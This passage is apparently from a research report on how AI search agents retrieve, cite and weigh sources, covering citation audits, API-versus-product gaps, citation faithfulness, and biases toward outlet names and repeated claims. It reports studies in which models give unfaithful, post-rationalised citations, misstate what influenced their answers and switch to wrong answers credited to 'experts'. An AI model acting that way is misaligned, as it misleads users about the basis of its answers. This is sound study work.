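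ChatGPT cited government sites most often (26.4% of citations), Perplexity cited academic sites most often (24.3%), and AI Overview cited commercial health sites most often (25.7%). Commercial sources had their largest share, 33.7%, in answers to questions about medication, which often cited sites such as drugs.com and GoodRx. News sites received at most 1% of citations on any product.

Only 11.3% of the citations for questions in Spanish were to the national web domains of Spanish-speaking countries. Many of the others were to Spanish pages on US government sites, which may suit a Spanish speaker in Texas better than one in Colombia. The researchers asked all the questions from the United States, so people in Colombia might see more local sources.

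For broader subjects, most of the recent figures come from firms that sell search-visibility services, which help businesses appear in search results and AI answers. One such firm, Ahrefs, publishes a monthly ranking. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2026) lists Wikipedia first, at 10.1%. The 50 percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of the citations that went to these 50 sites, not of all ChatGPT citations. If the 50 sites received 40% of all citations, for example, Wikipedia's overall share would be about 4%.

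The ranking also changes quickly. Nine of the 50 sites were new in November. The second-ranked site had lost 32% of its citations, and the fourth-ranked site had gained 55%. A year earlier, Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025) reported that ChatGPT suddenly began citing Reddit and Wikipedia far less in September 2025.

*ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported in October 2026, using Ahrefs data, that health agencies, research bodies and regulators had risen in the US ranking of ChatGPT's most-cited sites, while sites that explain things to the public had fallen. Searchable, another visibility firm, found that the number of pages ChatGPT shows it consulted rose overnight from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer, with regulators gaining the most. The firm does not know whether ChatGPT began to read more pages or only to disclose more of them,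 so a change in what ChatGPT displays could be mistaken for a change in what it reads.

Two other reports from that month concern journalism. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI is now a decision layer for customers’*, reports that Semrush found ChatGPT cited news more than Gemini or Google's AI tools did. This is compatible with the tiny share of news in the mental health audit, because people rarely need news coverage to learn the symptoms of depression. Waugh (2026), in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, reports on a visibility firm's study of UK towns, which found that ChatGPT and Gemini often used official sources instead of local publishers, even on councils and crime.

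The council's website is probably the best source for bin collection times, but in a dispute about whether the council wasted money, the council has the most to hide, and an answer based only on its website could leave out everything a local reporter had uncovered. Weak local coverage may also make agents more likely to use partisan sites that look like local newspapers.

Visibility firms have a reason to make these rankings seem important and unpredictable, because that makes their services easier to sell. Their samples are often very large. Stox's *The 10 Most Mentioned Domains for ChatGPT, Perplexity, and AI Overviews*, for example, uses 957,000 ChatGPT prompts from June 2025. But each firm chooses which prompts to track, and we would learn little about where people get their political information from even a million prompts about products.

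### Answers without a search

Citation counts leave out answers that cite no website. These made up 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Those tests used 2025 models, but Southern reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT still answered most questions from free, logged-out users without searching.

In the tests by Amani and colleagues, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web when answering 140 of the 1,000 prompts. If it had cited Wikipedia in 30 of those 140 answers, an audit of answers with citations would show Wikipedia in 21% of them, compared with 3% of all 1,000 answers. Wikipedia might also have shaped many of the other 860 answers through training, which a count of citations could not detect.

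Asking the agent for its sources doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues also put their questions to gpt-5.4-mini through OpenAI's API, which lets developers send questions from their own programs. The model could search whenever it wanted. It searched for 12.1% of the plain questions, and for 88.4% when the researchers added a request to list its sources. In most cases, then, the request made the model search when it otherwise wouldn't have. The sources it found were not the basis of the answer it would have given to the plain question, and the new answer might have been different.

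The effect on the ChatGPT product was much smaller. Its average number of citations per English answer rose from 27.3 to 37.2, and a few extremely long lists account for much of both averages.

### Does OpenAI's API match ChatGPT?

Many researchers run audits through APIs because this is easier than operating a website thousands of times. The citations they collect this way can be very different from the ones users see.

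*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad et al., 2026) compared ChatGPT with OpenAI's API, using GPT-5.3 Instant in both. The researchers asked 401 multiple-choice questions from two tests of safety and social bias, three times each in each setting. With search on, only 4% of the pages cited for a question, and 7% of the websites, appeared in both ChatGPT's answers and the API's. A model can answer many such questions without looking anything up, so the pages it cites may be fairly arbitrary. Questions that require research might produce more overlap.

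*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested ChatGPT with more natural questions. The researchers selected 80 questions that people had asked AI search systems, half in Chinese and half in English. For each of two models, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5, they put every question to ChatGPT 20 times and to the API 20 times. They also collected up to five pages of Google results per question. ChatGPT's website sends the browser data listing the pages found and the references selected, so the researchers could examine these as well as the visible answer.

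The table gives the percentage of ChatGPT's cited pages and websites that turned up in each of the other sets.

| Where the researchers looked | Pages, GPT-5.3 | Websites, GPT-5.3 | Pages, GPT-5.5 | Websites, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google results | 9.4% | 26.1% | 6.4% | 22.8% |
| Pages the API cited | 12.3% | 23.3% | 13.0% | 23.9% |
| All pages the API found | 22.9% | 38.3% | 22.5% | 38.1% |
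| Google results and all API pages together | 28.3% | 50.3% | 26.2% | 48.7% |

Even with Google and the API combined, an auditor would miss almost three quarters of the pages that ChatGPT cited and about half of the websites. ChatGPT also cited few of the pages that the API cited, only 16.4% with GPT-5.3 and 23.3% with GPT-5.5 in any of its 20 runs.

Some of the mismatch comes from chance, because ChatGPT finds partly different pages each time it is asked the same question. Over 20 runs of the same question, more than 40% of the pages it found appeared in only one run, and fewer than 10% appeared in at least 14. Any two runs shared about 30% of their combined pages. Jiang and colleagues did not compare one batch of 20 ChatGPT runs with another, which would have shown how much mismatch to expect from chance alone. Their count of cited pages also includes supporting pages that ChatGPT attaches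 to a reference but may not display.

Rewritten queries probably explain some of the gap with Google. In every GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 run where the queries were visible, ChatGPT had changed the user's wording. For Chinese questions, it searched only in English in 67.0% of the GPT-5.3 runs and 69.6% of the GPT-5.5 runs. When an agent answers in Chinese but searches only in English, the pages it retrieves are more likely to weaken any Chinese state media slant it learned in training than to reinforce it.

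How well an API represents a product seems to depend on the company. Nguyen and colleagues compared the mix of source types, such as government or academic sites, cited by each product and by a model from the same company's API. The average difference per type was 1.1 percentage points for Perplexity, 4.0 for Google and 10.6 for OpenAI. For the English questions, ChatGPT cited 641 websites and gpt-5.4-mini cited 21, so an audit that used that model to describe ChatGPT would have been badly wrong. The companies do not disclose which models run their free products, so the OpenAI gap may partly reflect a weaker model.

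### Is the link right?

A complete list of ChatGPT's citations would not show whether they are good. A citation can be right in three ways: the link leads to the page it claims to, the page supports the sentence, and the agent wrote the sentence because of the page. A citation can be right in any one of these ways and wrong in another.

Links are the easiest part of a citation to check. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, describes an early test of eight AI search tools, run in March 2025 by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The Tow Center gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. It chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools still answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly,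 and 154 of Grok 3's 200 answers linked to error pages.

Most people don't ask agents to identify an article from an excerpt, and an agent that writes its answer from pages it has just opened should make fewer mistakes of this kind. All eight tools have also changed a great deal since the test. So the test is best read as evidence that a link in an AI answer could be made up, which many users in 2025 would not have suspected.

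A working link can also lead to an irrelevant page. In the 2026 mental health audit, one answer about anxiety medication cited a dozen Mayo Clinic pages along with Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise. An answer about diagnosing depression cited Synology DSM, a storage system, presumably because psychiatrists use a diagnostic manual called the DSM. Such cases were rare, and these pages are unlikely to mislead anyone seeking medical advice. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that someone could exploit the same confusion by giving a harmful site a name that resembles a trusted one.

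### Does the page support the sentence?

To check whether a citation supports a sentence, someone has to read the sentence and the cited page together. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had human raters do this for four AI search engines. They found that 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. A single accuracy score would mix up these two measures. An engine could score perfectly on the second by citing one page correctly and leaving every other sentence without a source.

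Later evidence suggests that the problem persisted. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. The 31% cannot be compared directly with the 2023 figures, because the journalists judged whole answers, and one bad attribution could be enough to fail a long answer.

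Partial support is harder to judge than a complete mismatch. Suppose a page reports that a minimum-wage rise in one state had no statistically significant effect on employment, and the agent writes that minimum-wage rises don't cost jobs. The agent has left out the state and treated a failure to detect an effect as proof that there was none. A hurried reader would still accept the citation, because the page is on the right subject and its finding resembles the agent's claim.

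### Did the page cause the sentence?

A cited page can support a sentence without having influenced it. A model that learned Claude Shannon's birth date in training might write it without using the retrieved pages, then cite one that contains the date. The reader would see the same sentence and citation if the model had taken the date from that page.

The way to find out is to remove the cited page and ask again. The rest of the material has to stay the same, since an agent that runs a new search may simply find a replacement. In the notation used earlier for the sources S:

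effect of page d = P(answer | question, S, weights) − P(answer | question, S without d, weights)

An agent might read five pages on the minimum wage, conclude that small rises have little effect on employment, and cite page D. If it reaches this conclusion in 90% of runs with page D but only 30% without it, D was a major cause. If the figure without D is 88%, D had little effect, even though the agent cited it and even if everything on it supports the conclusion. Tests of fact-checking with and without web search make the same comparison, but remove all the pages at once.

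The agent has to answer many times in each condition because its answers vary even when the condition stays the same. Encarnación and colleagues found that in up to 21% of cases, repeating the same prompt in the same setting did not always produce the same choice. If an agent reached the conclusion in 18 of 20 runs with page D and 17 of 20 without it, the difference could easily be due to chance.

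Duplicate pages can also hide a source's influence on an answer. In the earlier example with nine copies of one press release, an agent might cite only one copy. Removing that copy probably wouldn't change the answer, because eight others would remain, but removing all nine could reverse it. An auditor therefore needs to remove pages one at a time and also remove together all the pages that make the same claim.

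One pair of answers in the study by Encarnación and colleagues comes close to a natural version of this test. ChatGPT and the API chose the same answer to a question about hurtful language, but ChatGPT cited HelpGuide and Psychology Today, while the API cited Netsweeper, a web-filtering company. The API also chose that answer with search off, so none of the three sites can have been necessary for the choice, though they may have affected the explanation.

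*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the model really relied on the document, and uses "post-rationalisation" for a citation that the model attaches to something it had already learned elsewhere. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. That is an upper figure from one experimental setting, and the rate in a commercial agent in 2026 could be very different. But it shows that checking only whether a document supports a claim can miss a common failure. It also fits the finding by Afendulev and colleagues that a model's report of its source can change while the answer stays the same.

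Post-rationalised citations still help readers check whether a sentence is true, because they can open the cited page whenever the model found it. But these citations could mislead readers about whose views shaped the answer, which may really have come from many web pages in the training corpus.

Pages can also influence an answer without being cited. In the data from Jiang and colleagues, ChatGPT found an average of 18.7 main pages per run with GPT-5.3 and cited 5.6, including supporting pages. With GPT-5.5, it found 23.5 and cited 6.5. Ahrefs analysed 1.4 million ChatGPT prompts and found that a higher share of retrieved pages, about half, were cited, but noted that ChatGPT probably never opened some of the others. An uncited page might have supplied the words for the agent's next query or led it to ignore a page with the opposite view. The removal test also works for these pages if the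 auditor knows which ones they were.

### Can an answer be traced to training text?

When an agent answers from its model's weights, there is no retrieved page to remove and usually nothing to cite. The most practical tools for tracing such answers search the training corpus for matching passages. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released one for its own models, OLMoTrace, which builds on the infini-gram program. Within seconds, it finds long stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, highlights them and shows the original documents.

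Such a tool can show that a striking phrase was in the corpus, and where, which helps a user recognise a recited slogan or see that a confident claim matches a joke on a forum. It cannot find documents that express the same idea in other words, and most of what a model learns about a subject such as the minimum wage probably comes from many documents with different wording. A match also doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. If the model had read "the evidence is mixed" in a million places, it would have written the phrase without the document the tool found.

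Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a particular training passage had carried slightly more weight in training. They can therefore estimate a passage's effect even when it shares no words with the output. Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). For small models, the most influential passages often shared words with the output. For larger models, they were more often related to it in theme and were sometimes in another language. The estimates rely on mathematical approximations and take a lot of computing, and the researchers could search only a sample of the training data for each output.

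The most direct test is to train a model again with different text, as Waight and colleagues did when they added Chinese state news to the training data of a small Llama model. This can show that a body of text has an effect, but repeating it for every document behind a single answer would be infeasible.

These methods all need the training corpus, and influence functions also need the weights. Outsiders have neither for ChatGPT and Claude, but they can test for memorised text, as Waight and colleagues did with state propaganda. A passage that a model fails to complete may still have been in the corpus and shaped the model's answers.

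## When sources disagree, which does the model believe?

An agent that looks up the minimum wage will probably find pages that contradict each other. It can accept one page's claim, look for a middle position or report the disagreement. If it accepts one claim, the reason might be the evidence on the page, the name of the source or the number of pages that repeat the claim. These often go together on the web, because a well-known outlet may have better evidence and more sites may copy it. Researchers separate their effects by keeping the content fixed and changing only the name or the number of copies.

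### The same story under different names

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of names on twelve small and mid-sized models from six companies, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4. In their news test, each model acted as a news editor and chose which of two equivalent stories to publish, based on which met higher journalistic standards. The two stories carried different outlets' names. ChatGPT wrote the stories, on topics such as a concert in Chicago that ended early because of rain. The names came from 60 real outlets, of which 20 leaned left, 20 leaned right and 20 were centrist.

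An outlet's score is the percentage of its comparisons that it won. If names made no difference, every outlet would score about 50%. If a model always followed a fixed ranking, the scores would run evenly from 0% to 100%, and their standard deviation (a measure of spread) would be about 29 points, the largest possible value. The actual standard deviation was 18.1 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 21.1 for Qwen2.5 7B and 10.7 for the smallest Llama model, so the names clearly affected the models' choices but did not determine all of them.

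The researchers also asked the models which of two outlets had higher standards, without showing them any articles. GPT-4.1 Mini's spread rose to 29.0 points, so its ranking of the outlets was almost perfectly fixed. Models with strong preferences mostly agreed on which outlets were best, perhaps because they were trained on many of the same web pages.

The preferences a model states when asked about sources do not reliably predict how it will treat them. The ranking models stated closely matched the ranking shown by their choices between articles in some cases, but for other models the match was poor. In one version of the test, the researchers replaced outlets' names with their follower counts on X. GPT-4.1 Mini favoured smaller followings when asked directly, but larger ones when it chose between articles. Much newer models also give poor accounts of what influenced them. *Did the Model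 Use That?* (2026) reports that when a suggestion had swayed the answer, Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged this in only 10% of cases and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%.

Some of the preferences were sensible. Khan and colleagues also gave the models pairs of paraphrased research abstracts, labelled with different journals and conferences, and asked which paper to put on a university reading list. The models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medicine and 19% of the time for computer vision. Similarly, they preferred the retailer Best Buy in 97% of comparisons for electronics but only 51% for groceries. Other preferences were odd. For papers on computational linguistics, the models ranked the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* above a leading workshop on machine translation.

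The preference also depended on how the name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the account name @apfactcheck. The model apparently did not always connect the account name with the organization.

### Left, centre and right

To see how much an outlet's name matters when the articles also differ in content, as they do in ordinary use, Khan and colleagues collected coverage of 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that groups a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each event. The model again acted as an editor and picked one of the three articles.

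The test had six versions. One hid the outlets' names, and another showed them. A third showed the names but added an instruction that the model not let its preconceptions about outlets sway it. The other three swapped the names between two of the political sides, so that an article from a right-leaning outlet might appear under the name of a left-leaning one.

Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and showing the outlets' names strengthened this preference. The models chose articles from right-leaning outlets much more readily when those articles carried left-leaning or centrist names, so the name could outweigh the content. Smaller models chose more evenly among the three groups of outlets, in line with their weaker preferences in the first test.

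This complicates claims about political bias. A model that recommends mostly left-leaning articles might favour their arguments or just the outlets that published them, and removing the outlets' names would help only in the second case. The models also had reason to consider reputation, because they were asked about journalistic standards and an outlet's record is relevant to whether an article meets them. These experiments were not designed to test whether such a preference is justified.

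Models' citations show a similar pattern. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found that political bias in the choice of outlets strongly influenced which news articles models cited. In *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), the researchers gave models a list of ten outlets to use. ChatGPT and Claude cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN most, and rarely cited Fox News, the *New York Post* or the *Washington Examiner*. Gemini almost always cited something outside the list. The researchers didn't swap the outlets' names, however, so that result could also reflect differences in what the outlets had published.

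To find where the preferences came from, Khan and colleagues searched ten public training corpora and counted the documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high.

That rules out only a very simple explanation. A document that accuses Fox News of having no journalistic standards counts the same as one that praises it, so the models could still have learned the outlets' reputations from these corpora. The models' own training data is also not public. Post-training must play some part, because two models built on the same pretrained Llama behaved differently. In the paired-article test, Meta's version had a spread of 19.0 points and DeepSeek's had 4.1.

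### Invented facts from invented sources

When a source is a real outlet, what the model has already learned about that outlet can affect whether the model believes it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this by inventing both the sources and the facts. They started with 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other things, and changed one detail at a time to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. In one pair, both tables describe a small business owner called Sarah Kim, but one gives her date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. Sarah Kim is fictional, so a model cannot have learned her date of birth in training.

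The sources were also fictional and included government offices such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, local newspapers, private individuals with common names, and social media users with random usernames. The researchers tested 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to answer A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter.

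Their measure of source preference is the change in that probability when the sources appear:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose table A gives the 1986 date and comes from the registry, while table B gives the 1987 date and comes from a social media user. A hypothetical model gives A a probability of 60% when the sources are unnamed, because it tends to favour whichever table comes first. Naming the sources raises this to 75%, so the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points.

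The researchers then swap the order of the tables. The 1986 date now comes second, and its probability is 40% without names and 51% with them, a preference of 11 points. The average over both orders is 13 points. The tendency to favour the first table affects both probabilities, so subtracting one from the other removes most of its effect. But if a model picks the first table almost regardless of what is in it, adding names can change its answer only slightly, and the measure may understate how much that model favours some sources.

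All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a source than to one marked as having none. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 preferred government offices and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. In the combined ranking, government came first and newspapers second, with individuals and social media users roughly level below them. Every model's ranking was also consistent, so one that preferred government to newspapers and newspapers to individuals also preferred government to individuals.

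The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. To check that the models were not just favouring larger numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. Most models slightly favoured local newspapers, people with academic titles, women and older people.

When asked which source was more credible, the models stated stronger preferences than their answers showed, as in the study by Khan and colleagues. Across 195 combinations of a model and a pair of sources, the stated preference was significantly stronger in the same direction in 139 and significantly reversed in 38.

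A consistent preference can still be small. For Gemma 3 4B, replacing two unnamed sources with a government office and a social media user raised the average probability of the government's answer by only 3.4 points.

### The same claim twice

Repetition had a much larger effect. Schuster and colleagues paired one table from a government office with a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways. The table below shows how much each way changed the models' average source preference, compared with using one table from each source.

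| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift | Side the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.90 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 points | Social media |
| One table that named two users | 6.17 points | Government |

The models responded mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of users who agreed. Showing one user's table twice reversed the preference for government in all 13 models, although the repetition added no evidence. Naming a second user who agreed, without repeating the table, barely changed their preferences. Two users with a table each shifted preferences by an average of only about 4 points more than one user whose table appeared twice.

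This is a more basic mistake than treating the nine copies of a press release in the earlier example as independent reports. Both tables carried the same username, so the models had all the information they needed to discount the copy.

Repetition had the strongest effect when neither claim had a source, and a weaker effect when a named source opposed the repeated claim. Similarly, people tend to judge a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, a mistake psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

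The size of the effect on the real web is uncertain. A harness could easily remove identical tables, and Schuster and colleagues accept that this would have solved the problem in their experiment. But websites often rewrite a news agency story or copy only part of it, which makes duplicates harder to detect. The experiment does not show whether a paraphrase has the same effect as an exact copy. A developer might also want to keep some duplicates, because two sources that independently report the same figure provide more evidence than one.

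### Evidence that only looks good

A source's name and the repetition of a claim are poor substitutes for judging the evidence itself. An early paper, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), studied how models judge evidence by comparing web pages on opposite sides of controversial questions. The models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored features that people value, such as scientific references.

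Newer models do respond to signs of careful research, but they may not check whether the research makes sense. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested three Claude 4.5 models, GPT-5.4 and two open models. Each model had to read workplace conversations in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of customer retention, the return on advertising or the prevalence of a disease, and then give its own estimate.

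The researchers measured how far one source that disagreed with the rest could pull the model's estimate:

pull = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's estimate − average of the others)

A pull of 0 means the model stayed with the other sources, and a pull of 1 means it adopted the dissenter's figure. In one conversation, the other sources put customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst put it at 49%, with a confidence interval (a range that allows for sampling error) of 48.97% to 49.03%. With the scenario's sample of 2,400, the interval should have been about 4 points wide, not 0.06. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval looked suspicious, but it still gave the analyst significant weight and estimated retention at 52% to 55%, a pull of 0.82 to 0.91.

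Impossible statistics were generally almost as persuasive as valid ones. When the dissenter described a plausible method, the average pull on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.48 and 0.58. Both models identified the impossible interval every time when researchers showed them the retention claim alone and asked for a statistical review. But they usually failed to act on the error when they had to combine several sources.

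The models gave little weight to a bare claim or to a description of a method that was plainly wrong for the subject. They reasonably gave weight to a source that described a good method, even when three other sources agreed on a different answer. But they were wrong to keep giving it that weight when its reported numbers could not have come from that method.

An agent might also believe an unknown blogger who describes an invented survey in detail over a statistics office that states its figure without explanation. None of these experiments tested whether a detailed method can outweigh a well-known name.

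### Can instructions correct the preference?

The simplest remedy, telling the model to ignore the names, did little to reduce the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets in the AllSides test by Khan and colleagues, and sometimes increased it. The instruction asked the model to put aside its preconceptions about outlets and consider only whether the article was balanced and supported by evidence.

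Schuster and colleagues had more success by telling the models to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility and disregard simple repetition. This moved the answers back towards government sources, but only Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two largest models in the study, returned to its original ranking. The others could still rank a repeated social media claim above a government one.

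Instructions sometimes work. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested a model that can read both text and images. Telling it to weigh only the evidence in an article and ignore the outlet reduced the effect of the outlet's name by 89%. A similar instruction failed for Khan and colleagues, so the wording alone probably does not explain the difference. The studies used different models, and the model in *Brand-as-Memory* judged the credibility of one article instead of choosing among three.

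Models can also respond well to instructions about what to look for. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano choose between Amazon sellers offering the same product. It picked the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. A price is easy to read from the page, but to ignore a familiar outlet's name, the model must judge the article as if the name were absent. Having the harness remove the name before the model reads the article would be more dependable, though it would also remove useful information about the outlet's record.

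Pradhan and Goley found that a general instruction to think critically made almost no difference. An instruction to check each source's statistics reduced the pull of impossible numbers on most models, but also the pull of valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which fits Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the pull fell by 0.15 for impossible statistics and 0.17 for valid ones. But for Claude Opus 4.5 it fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and 0.05 for valid ones. The instruction did help that model tell them apart, but not enough, because impossible statistics still had a pull of about 0.43.

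### Training a model to discount copies

Schuster and colleagues also tried training Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in their study, further so that it would give the same answer whether a claim appeared once or twice. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to match the teacher's answers.

For each conflict, the teacher saw every table once. The student saw the same conflict in two versions, one without repetition and one with one of the tables repeated. The training program adjusted the student to reduce this quantity:

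loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities for A and B differ from the teacher's. The first part keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to those of the original model. The second part, which has four times the weight, penalises the student when a repeated table changes its answer. The student never learns which source is correct.

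The training used 1,500 conflicts with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The researchers then tested the student on new conflicts with government offices and social media users, and added an instruction to consider credibility. When a claim with no source appeared twice against a government claim, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. When the repeated claim came from social media, the shift fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

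The student kept most of its original preference for government sources over no source, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. Its preference for government over social media rose from 3.4 points to 9.1, which may or may not be desirable. Since the training included neither kind of source, the student had evidently learned something general about repetition. But it learned this from pairs of tidy tables, so a long web page that paraphrases another might still sway it. The 79.2% reduction depends on the added instruction as well as the training.

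### Do more capable models weigh sources better?

Most of this evidence comes from small or open models. In the study by Khan and colleagues, larger models had stronger preferences, so there is no reason to expect source preference to disappear as models improve. Stronger preferences could help if models preferred more reliable sources, but the available tests suggest that they often do not.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5, on questions with numerical answers. After each model answered, they told it that one of 132 real news sites gave a different figure and asked again. A model that weighed sources well would change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. The correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability averaged only 0.03, where 0 means no relationship.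 The correlation with the site's popularity was 0.07. Newer and larger models were no better at taking reliability into account.

A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the strong preferences that Khan and colleagues found. They showed outlets side by side and asked about journalistic standards, which makes reputation hard to overlook. Ashkinaze and colleagues named one outlet at a time and asked for a number. A model can know a good deal about outlets without using that knowledge. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate a site's reliability before answering again, the ratings agreed moderately well with established ones, and the models took reliability into account somewhat more, though the correlation was still only 0.09.

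General labels for a source, such as "expert", can have a larger effect than the names of particular news sites. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a note that someone had chosen a particular wrong option. On questions it had first answered correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the wrong option 37.0% of the time when the note said a subject expert had chosen it, 12.9% when it said most people had, and 1.3% when it said another AI assistant had. GPT-5.4 switched 17.0% of the time for the expert and 9.1% for the majority. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the models had little chance to work out that the expert was wrong.

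Differences between developers can be much larger. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) found that crediting a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned 87.5% of Grok 4.20's correct answers, 44.7% of GPT-5.4's and 0.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The tests set a source against what the model already knew, not against another source, but they suggest that language models don't inevitably defer to authoritative labels.

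Many of these experiments also forced the models to choose, whereas an agent can tell the user that its sources disagree. Schuster and colleagues tested this option by adding "Can't be answered" as a third choice. With no sources named, this was the best answer, because nothing in the tables favoured either version. Qwen2.5 32B chose it with an average probability of 59.4% and Llama 3.1 70B with 43.9%, but none of the three OLMo 2 models exceeded 1%. Naming the sources made little difference for most models, and 11 of the 13 still preferred government offices and newspapers when they picked a side.

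*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that five frontier models also varied substantially in how openly they reported a conflict between a document and what they had learned in training. When experts disagree, as they do on the minimum wage, an agent that picks the most familiar name or the most repeated claim without mentioning the disagreement leaves the user unaware of it.

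## How far does the answer change when the sources are changed?

The most direct way to measure source dependence is to change the sources while keeping the question and the model fixed. Researchers have swapped search engines, small sets of documents and the language of the pages. The effects on the answer range from no detectable change to a complete reversal.

### Five documents and their mirror image

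Suppose an agent has to recommend for or against a higher minimum wage. With invented numbers, it recommends the rise in 80% of runs after reading five articles in favour, and in 35% of runs after reading five equally forceful articles against. The contrast is 45 points:

contrast = P(in favour | set A) − P(in favour | mirror image of A) = 80% − 35% = 45 points

A contrast of zero would mean that the slant of the articles made no difference. An agent should respond to evidence, so a large contrast is not necessarily a fault, but it means that whoever chooses the articles has a lot of influence over the recommendation. The contrast doesn't show which set of articles had more effect. If the agent recommends the rise 75% of the time with no articles, the articles against it account for 40 of the 45 points.

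Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, measured such contrasts for remote work. A language model wrote 100 short posts, ranging from strongly pro-office to strongly pro-remote and from calm to inflammatory. An agent read five posts that leaned one way, or five that leaned equally far the other way in a similar tone. It then made six decisions for a company, such as whether to order everyone back to the office and whether attendance should count in performance reviews. Each decision had an office-centred, a hybrid and a remote-centred option, scored 0, 1 and 2, so a contrast of 1 means the average decision moved by one step.

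Usman then gave the agent 45 other posts, 35 leaning one way and 10 neutral. The agent read them over nine turns and reacted to each one, as if scrolling through a social media feed. Running this long version for every model and decision is expensive, so it would be useful if the effect of five posts predicted the effect of 45. Usman tested this on three small open models that had not been used to design the experiment, with six decisions each, for a total of 18 cases.

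The short test predicted the long one well. The rank correlation between them, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.855. Assuming that 45 posts would have the same effect as five gave an average error of 0.17, while assuming no effect gave an average error of 0.44. But the short test flagged only 9 of the 13 cases in which the long test produced a contrast of at least 0.2, so a low score on the short test does not prove that a model is hard to sway.

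The effects depended on the decision as well as the model. On the company's general work policy, the one-sided posts moved the answer of IBM's Granite 4 by a full step and barely moved LFM2.5's. The answer of a third model, Apertus, moved by 0.85 on the same decision, but on performance reviews it moved by 0.35 in the opposite direction to the posts.

### Selection, order and warnings

One-sided posts could sway an agent through their content or the order in which it reads them. To separate the two effects, Usman had Llama 3.2 3B read 50 posts per run. When 40 posts favoured office work and 10 were neutral, the model chose the hybrid policy in 34 of 50 runs. When the posts were balanced or mostly pro-remote, it chose remote-first in every run. In the order test, which used the same 50 posts throughout, it made no statistically significant difference whether the model read the pro-office posts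 early or late.

The selection result comes from one small model, because the only other model in this part of the study, Gemma 4, chose the hybrid policy in all 300 runs. Order may still matter elsewhere, since Zhao and colleagues found that a document's rank influenced several models. None of the posts contained instructions to the agent or a planted false record, so a filter for either would remove nothing.

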